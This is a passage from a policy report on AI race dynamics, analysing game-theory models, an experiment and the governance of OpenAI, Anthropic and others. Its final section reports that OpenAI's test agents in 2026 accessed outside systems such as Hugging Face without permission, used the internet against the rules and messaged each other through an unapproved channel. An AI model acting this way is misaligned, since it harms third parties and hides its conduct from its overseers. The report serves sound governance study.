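| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about their own and their rivals' capabilities adds danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut them to stay ahead.

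Adding teams does not always raise the chance of disaster. When µ is 4, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Shared goals reduce *e*. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building human-level AI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). An assessor could ask who at OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and whether anyone has ever considered the question for a particular company.

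The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the race has one finish, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no team can respond to what another has just done. It is useful for seeing the direction of a pressure's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Would fewer companies be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

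The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. This can be rational for each firm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the winner earns $30 billion, but AGI brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost every firm $50 billion, including any that had left the race. With ten equal firms, each expects to win $3 billion and lose $5 billion, so each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out gives up the expected $3 billion and still expects to lose the $5 billion, because the other nine carry on. The critical number in this example is six, because with six firms each firm's expected prize equals its expected loss.

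In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they can also make it safer, because firms can put some of them into safety. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. A government that restricts chips could therefore help or harm, depending on how many firms there are. The model is theoretical, and an assessor can't use it to tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

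One of its predictions is directly relevant to the claim that others will not stop. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from losing a few months, according to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work.

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), every firm ends up with a product, and a catastrophe happens if the least restrained firm exceeds an unknown limit. A firm that is more careful than the rest gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the firms therefore settle on the same level of restraint, and the most reckless firm determines what that level can be.

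In that model, a single developer would be the safest, and two rivals are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The reward for becoming slightly more reckless depends on (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. That fraction is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many firms.

The models give different results partly because they describe different kinds of competition. In the Chicago model, firms race to be first, while in Polborn's they compete with finished products, which looks more like the chatbot market. A regulator who hopes to make AI safer by encouraging mergers should therefore say which kind of competition she thinks the companies are in.

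### When companies would slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time, from a full stop (0) to a race (1). Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

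Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ, the two companies earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing only when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 20 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half its full speed. The right-hand side is then 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk were 9 per cent, both companies would be worse off slowing down together, so neither would want an agreement to do so, even a perfectly enforced one. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that companies that also cared about harm to society would be more willing to slow down.

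In the full model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be stable, much as in the stag hunt. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is stable. The earlier example would change in the same way if a second rushed release added another 10 per cent chance of the accident. Each company would lose $5 billion if both rushed, while a company that waited while its rival rushed would lose $3 billion, so waiting would be best whatever the rival did.

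*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a gloomier result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. The stag hunt table shows how that can happen. Once B has rushed, A bears the $4 billion loss whichever option it chooses, so raising the loss to $400 billion would not change A's choice. This reasoning depends on whether one company's restraint still reduces the danger after another has gone ahead. An executive who says it does not should be able to explain why a second dangerous model would not add to the risk.

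Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose once and cannot react to each other. When companies can react, each needs to see what the other is doing before it can safely hold back. An assessor should ask how long a company uses its best model internally before rivals or regulators learn what it can do.

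### An imitation race with 338 players

Experiments can show whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play competing technology companies in pairs. The analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved her one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

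The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for someone who always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for someone who played it less often. Even in the riskiest group, a player could beat a rival who always played Safe by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. That player would have a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but would otherwise win all 100 points instead of sharing them.

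The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

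The players were not executives, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. Every group also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. Still, if the copying is real, a company that says "others will not stop" has some influence over whether they do, because its own restraint makes a rival's restraint more likely.

### Testing "if we stop, others will not"

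An executive who makes this claim may be answering a different question from the one she was asked. If the safety head has asked for two more weeks of tests, the relevant question is what rivals could gain in two weeks, not whether they would stop for a year.

Even if rivals would never stop, it does not follow that going ahead is safer. Suppose a careful company would run a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it built a powerful system first, its rival would run an 8 per cent risk, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 6.5 per cent. If the careful company withdrew and the rival carried on as before, the risk would rise to 8 per cent. But if the rival spent longer on testing because nobody was close behind, the risk might fall to 4 per cent, and staying in the race would be more dangerous than withdrawing.

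The assessor can ask for the company's dated forecast of its rivals' releases and compare it with what they did. She can also check how rivals responded to earlier delays, including OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. The executive's case is stronger if the rivals kept to their planned release dates, and weaker if they moved their own releases back.

The most revealing question is whether the executive would still release the model if she were certain that her rivals would wait. If she would, rivals are not her reason for refusing to wait. If she says she would wait, she ought to want inspections and common rules, and the assessor can look for evidence that the company has asked for them. Bueno de Mesquita, speaking to the Harris School of Public Policy, pointed out that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules for everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.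 A company's support for such rules therefore makes its complaint about rivals more believable, though it doesn't prove that the company is public-spirited.

### One mistaken company is enough

When several companies decide separately whether to release similar models, an unsafe release becomes more likely, even if all of them are honest and none cares about profit or beating the others. Suppose six companies have similar models, all unsafe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the most optimistic company can release its model even if all the others hold theirs back.

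To bring the overall chance down to 10 per cent, each company would have to reduce its own error rate to about 1.7 per cent. Shared evidence weakens a rule requiring every reviewer's approval, but it lowers the risk here. Companies that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of at least one release falls back towards 10 per cent.

A company can also learn from its rivals' caution. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common and each company judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If two companies have judged a type of model unsafe and a third thinks it safe, the third should conclude that it has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. But a rival may have held back because it was short of chips, so others can infer little about safety from its silence alone. Companies would have to tell one another why they held a model back.

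### When customers pay for safety

Rivals can also push a company towards more safety. A bank can switch to a competitor if the AI model it buys leaks customers' data or gives them false advice. A company with a good reputation can charge more and hire people who would refuse to work elsewhere, and the threat of lawsuits gives it another reason to be careful. Anthropic presents its safety record to investors as a selling point, which suggests that some people will pay for safety.

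In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when such rewards are enough. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms can add their own training before they compete for customers.

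Competition makes the travel agencies more careful, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, the agencies then aim for about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profits.

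The provider has weaker incentives because it pays for all its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and its training carries over only partly to its customers' work (0.5 on another such scale), it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. This applies as long as the firms still do some training themselves.

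OpenAI and Anthropic are providers when they sell access to their models, so the encouraging result applies mainly to their customers. The main model has only one provider and does not include a race between AI companies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and studies ordinary errors that more training data can reduce.

The market encourages safety most when buyers can see the harm. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, and a leak of customers' data would cost it a tenth of that, or $6 billion. Tests costing $100 million would reduce the chance of a leak from 3 to 1 per cent. They would prevent an average loss of $120 million in revenue, more than they cost, so the company would pay for them without regulation.

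Suppose the flaw would instead help a criminal attack a hospital that is not a customer. If the tests cost the same and reduce the risk by the same amount, but the company would lose only 1 per cent of its revenue after an attack, the tests would save it just $12 million. Its customers might even prefer the untested model, because it refuses fewer requests. Liability could make up the difference if the hospital managed to trace the attack to the model.

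Concern for reputation also encourages safety work that people can see, which may not be the work that matters most. A company that sells itself as careful has more to lose from a visible failure, which gives it a reason to hide failures as well as prevent them. An assessor can ask the sales team which contracts the company won or lost because of safety, and what those customers asked about. If the customers asked about data leaks and false answers, the market is probably rewarding work on those problems and little else.

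### Trying to agree on a pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist. Within days, more than 1,200 people had signed.

The letter's central complaint is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore all sign it. This helps explain the long list of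 names, but it also makes the list weaker evidence of support for a slowdown.

In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

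In a stag hunt, a company needs assurance that its rivals will wait too. Evaluators inside each company could provide it, particularly if they were allowed to tell rivals how advanced the unreleased models were. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company would rush even if it knew that its rival was waiting. Anthropic's 2026 rules promise a unilateral delay only in certain competitive situations.

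Government can supply the enforcement. Fortune reports that, before the letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities. These episodes show that an outside authority can hold back two American rivals within a short period. But they concerned access to finished models. An agreement on pace would also have to cover training and internal use, which are much harder to observe.

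Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement. Companies that agree to produce less can raise prices, so regulators are suspicious of any such deal. Felstead (2025) counts a joint pause among the useful forms of cooperation on safety, but identifies limits on output and the sharing of sensitive information as legal concerns. He adds that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if they would win. When Anthropic later raised the idea of a coordinated pause with verification, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

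Fudenberg and Koh cite writers who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies and their profits. A slowdown that kept new firms out while the leaders went on selling their existing models would justify that fear. An assessor can check whether the proposed limits also apply to the leaders' internal models. If an executive says antitrust law prevents her from talking to rivals about safety, the assessor should ask to see the legal advice and any request for guidance. Anthropic asked American regulators for such guidance in 2024.

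The other main objection is that Chinese companies would continue while American ones waited. In an essay about the two countries in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial lead in computing power. A lead makes a short delay less risky. If American companies were nine months ahead and all spent three extra months on testing, they would still be six months ahead, provided that nobody stole their models. Three such delays would use up the whole lead. An executive who cites China as a reason not to wait should say how long she thinks the lead is and how much of it the delay would use up.

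## Finding out who can overrule the executives

An executive who says that rivals leave her no choice may be right, but she shouldn't be the only judge of that. Other people, such as directors, the trustees of a special trust, or founders with extra votes, can usually overrule a chief executive, at least on paper. An assessor has to find out what right these people have to stop a release, whether they would hear of a danger in time, and what they would lose by acting.

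### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus began offering the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, decided to order from Airbus too. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it chose the quicker option of putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

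The engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which could make the nose rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if that training proved necessary. It also reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and it left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

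Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let their main claim, which was based largely on Boeing's own records, go ahead. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which dealt with risk, concentrated on financial risks. The board had no regular time for discussing safety, and no rule required managers to tell it about safety problems. The directors didn't hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

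At that stage, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' account was true. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The decision is therefore better evidence of what the law expects than of whether any one director was at fault.

Boeing set up a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. A safety committee can receive warnings but can't ensure that factory staff report them.

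### What directors have a duty to watch

The claim against Boeing's directors rested on a duty of oversight that a Delaware court described in 1996, in a case about the health-care company Caremark. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have one and deliberately ignore the warnings they receive through it.

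In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court held that directors must try to monitor "mission critical" risks, which for Blue Bell meant food safety. A court could reasonably treat dangerous abilities as mission critical at a company that sells little except AI models.

To prove a breach of this duty, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. A board that hears a warning, discusses it and goes ahead has usually done its duty, even if the decision was wrong. Judges have also been more willing to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a bad business risk, and much of what could go wrong with an AI model is not yet illegal. Any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

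A separate 2023 Delaware ruling extended the duty to executives within their own areas of responsibility, so a head of safety who deliberately suppressed a serious warning could also be liable.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Boeing's directors had the right to ground the plane but knew too little to exercise that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over decisions. A superior who knows less than her subordinate will often accept his recommendation, so the person with the information gains real authority.

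In a simplified version of their model, a board learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and managers do so with probability *e*. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best, which is worth 1 to it. If only the managers are informed, the board accepts their favourite, which is worth α to the board. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The board can therefore expect

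*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

Managers work harder to find good projects when they are likely to get their way. Suppose that *e* equals 1 − *E*. The board's expected result is then:

| | Board never informed | Board informed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Managers want nearly the same things (α = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Managers want different things (α = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.55 |

When directors and managers want similar things, the board does better to stay out of the details, because managers who expect interference bring the board fewer good ideas. This is a reasonable argument for leaving most product decisions to management. It is much weaker for a dangerous release, because directors with a public purpose may want something quite different from an executive whose wealth is in the company's shares.

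The board in this example accepts a release it cannot check only because α is positive. If directors expect an unexamined release to do more harm than good on average, they should refuse it until someone explains it to them.

### Reading charters and minutes

The documents that give people authority differ in how easily the company can change them.

| Document | What to look for | Who can usually change it |
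|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Who elects and removes directors, and which shares have special votes | The board and shareholders together |
| Committee charter | Whether a committee can order a delay or only advise one | The board |
| Safety framework | Who approves a release, and which uses need approval | Executives or the board |
| Minutes and board papers | What directors knew, when they knew it, and whether they have ever refused | Nobody, once the board has approved them |

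Anyone can read a listed company's prospectus and later public filings, but minutes are harder to get. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose demand them. Since 2025, it has mostly limited such demands to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders may not be able to get revealing emails. A regulator or an auditor may be able to ask for more.

To find out what directors knew, the assessor can check whether a few of the warnings appear in the board's papers from before the release. Minutes are often brief, so the board may have discussed a topic that they don't mention, but Delaware judges have been willing to infer that it didn't.

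Documents rarely show what people risk by saying no to the executives. A director may lose her seat, a safety committee may lose the cooperation of staff, and in either case the company's best researchers may leave for a rival. The assessor can ask when somebody last overruled the chief executive on an important matter and where that person works now.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI, and the charity's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

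OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but they depended on people they did not control. Staff were about to be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computing power and had a licence to use OpenAI's models. It offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

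If a hypothetical employee had shares worth $2 million and most of her colleagues left, her shares would be worth very little whether or not she had signed. Signing made Altman's return more likely, which protected her shares, and Microsoft's offer meant she would have a job even if he didn't return. Signing was therefore in her interest even if she thought the board might be right. Many people no doubt signed out of loyalty, or because the board had explained so little, but the number of signatures is still weak evidence about whether the dismissal was justified.

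Microsoft's offer also gave even a director who cared only about safety a good reason to give in. If the staff had moved, the board would have kept its authority over a nearly empty company, while the same people built the same kind of models at Microsoft, outside the charity's control.

The directors also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode doesn't directly test whether a board could hold back a model. Delaying a model by two months would have threatened the value of employees' shares far less than losing the chief executive did, and might not have started a revolt.

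### OpenAI's safety committee after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the business.

According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the same agreement, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

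On paper, the committee's power to halt releases is much stronger than the internal Safety Advisory Group's advisory role, but the committee has to know enough to step in and do so soon enough. An assessor should check whether it receives the test results or only a summary, and how many days before the launch they arrive. Like any release gate, this power comes too late for dangers that begin in training or internal tests.

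Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, but says of those directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself could also lose a lot of money. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a halted release cut that by a tenth, the foundation would lose $26 billion.

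OpenAI has taken some steps to limit the conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

The agreement could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

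### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no charity above it. Its prospectus of October 2026 describes five kinds of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explain:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake? |
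|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
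| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust has seats for five trustees who, according to Anthropic, have no financial interest in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

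The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. To stop a release against the founders' wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them, and those directors would then have to instruct the chief executive. That might take weeks, so a trust with this power can change a company's direction over a year but is badly placed to stop a launch that is only days away.

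The trust has a more direct say when Anthropic's safety framework requires the trust's approval for a Risk Report, but the company has revised that framework several times in 2026.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly assigns decisions about dangerous models to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a lot about proving a product is safe before selling it. But neither man has spent his career on AI, so the committee will depend on Anthropic's researchers, or on outsiders, to explain the test results.

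The trustees have a similar gap in AI safety expertise. The four in office at the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out that the trust's original AI safety experts had gone and that the risk of losing control of AI seemed poorly represented, though he added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that risk. Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

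### How the founders could remove the trust

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale. It also reports that dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote.

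A single founder can therefore save the trust. If all seven agree, the outcome depends on which shares count towards the majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's stake after the listing at 3.2 per cent of the A shares, or about 22 per cent for all seven. If only A shares counted, the founders would need the holders of about 36 per cent of the rest. If the F share counted too, the founders would already have a majority, so the second condition would add no constraint. Mowshowitz concludes that they would need the employees' support. An assessor should check the exact clause in the charter, because it determines whether anyone outside the founding group can protect the trust.

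Under the trust's 2023 design, a large majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and the majority required would grow over time, as the trust's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fortune reported that investors still had a similar power in June 2026. The new rules prevent investors from ending the trust alone and give each founder a veto over ending it.

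Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against them and neutralise their power. They might never have to, because trustees who expect to lose such a fight have a reason not to start one. A record without open conflict could therefore mean either that everyone agrees or that the trustees have given in.

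Staff have a lot at stake in such a dispute. NPR reports an estimate that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay lowered the share price by 5 per cent, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper, and a founder with $20 billion would lose $1 billion. The listing also makes it easier for worried employees to leave with their wealth, because employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were still waiting for a sale that depended on the company's survival.

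Business partners have influence without votes, much as Microsoft did. Dagens PS's *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering* reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic, compete with it and supply it with computing power, so any of them can make a decision expensive for the company.

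### Whether founder control makes a company safer

Anthropic argues that founder control protects safety decisions from shareholders who want faster returns. The prospectus warns that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Holders of A shares can sell if they dislike a delay, but they cannot vote out the people who ordered it. Dual-class companies are common enough that investors will accept them. Fifteen of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

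But the same votes would defeat shareholders who wanted more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, resisted activist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Granting the shareholders' requests might have protected children and saved the company money.

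Founder control therefore makes a company about as safe as its founders want it to be. Anthropic divides that control among seven people, which gives some protection against one person's bad judgement. But they have worked together for years and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their seven votes protect less than seven independent ones would.

The delay of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, is the best evidence for the favourable reading. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped the company delay it for several months, but that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, quotes a similar comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

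Mythos shows that the founders will accept a delay when the company is ahead and the trust agrees with them. A better test would be a release that the founders wanted and the trust's directors opposed, or a long delay while a rival was clearly ahead. An assessor should ask for the minutes of any meeting where the founders and those directors voted differently. If there are none, she should ask the trustees privately what they have wanted but not gotten.

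The balance will shift as founders leave. Once the F share lapses, the trust will still choose most of the directors, but the founders will no longer outvote everyone else on other matters. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. That makes a takeover harder, but shareholders will also need longer to replace directors who have stopped paying attention.

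### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each deserves. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and reach a result that some person of sound judgement could approve.

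That allows directors to delay a profitable model and helps them if a shareholder sues over the delay, but it rarely forces them to delay. A board could satisfy the law just as well by releasing the same model and citing the patients it might help.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe no legal duty to people merely because the public benefit would help them, so a hospital harmed by a model could not sue on that basis. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, its listing cut the minimum holding from roughly $30 billion to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A small fund that cares about safety could now bring a case, although it would probably lose unless the directors had ignored the public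 benefit altogether or had a personal stake in the decision.

The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. An assessor can check whether Anthropic's reports mention any decision that cost the company money.

Since 2020, Delaware law has by default let a company give up its status as a public benefit corporation if the board proposes the change and a simple majority of votes approves it. The founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough unless the charter requires more, but the directors whom the trust elects could refuse to propose the change. OpenAI faces an additional obstacle because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the foundation's duties as a charity.

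Investors may also make the purpose expensive to pursue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its status. If a delay then lowered the price further, the company would raise less money from each new share it sold, even if its founders had control.

### Google, Meta and xAI

AI developers at Google, Meta and xAI work inside much larger businesses, and none of these companies has a trust or charity that can replace directors. Google's founders hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

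Zuckerberg controls shareholder votes at Meta while owning less than 15 per cent of its shares. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, according to CNBC. It is now part of SpaceX, whose share listing in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk. Musk can therefore overturn a decision to release or withhold a model faster than any trust could.

A large parent company can more easily afford to delay a model because it has other income, but its directors also have more businesses to oversee. Alphabet's board has to think about advertising, data centres and self-driving cars, so it may spend little time on a report about a dangerous model. An assessor should find out whether a named committee receives those reports, as expected under the White House Accord, and whether any of its members could explain the most recent one.

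## A worked assessment of OpenAI from May to September 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing accessed outside computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. To judge OpenAI's decisions, an assessor needs to know who knew what, when they knew it, and what they chose to do about it. She doesn't need to know how the models gained access.

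### Six weeks of warnings

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an unapproved channel to exchange messages with other agents. The team also saw agents using the internet when the rules of the exercise forbade it.

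On Saturday 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. The responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and recognised that the agents were exchanging messages and using that channel to move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

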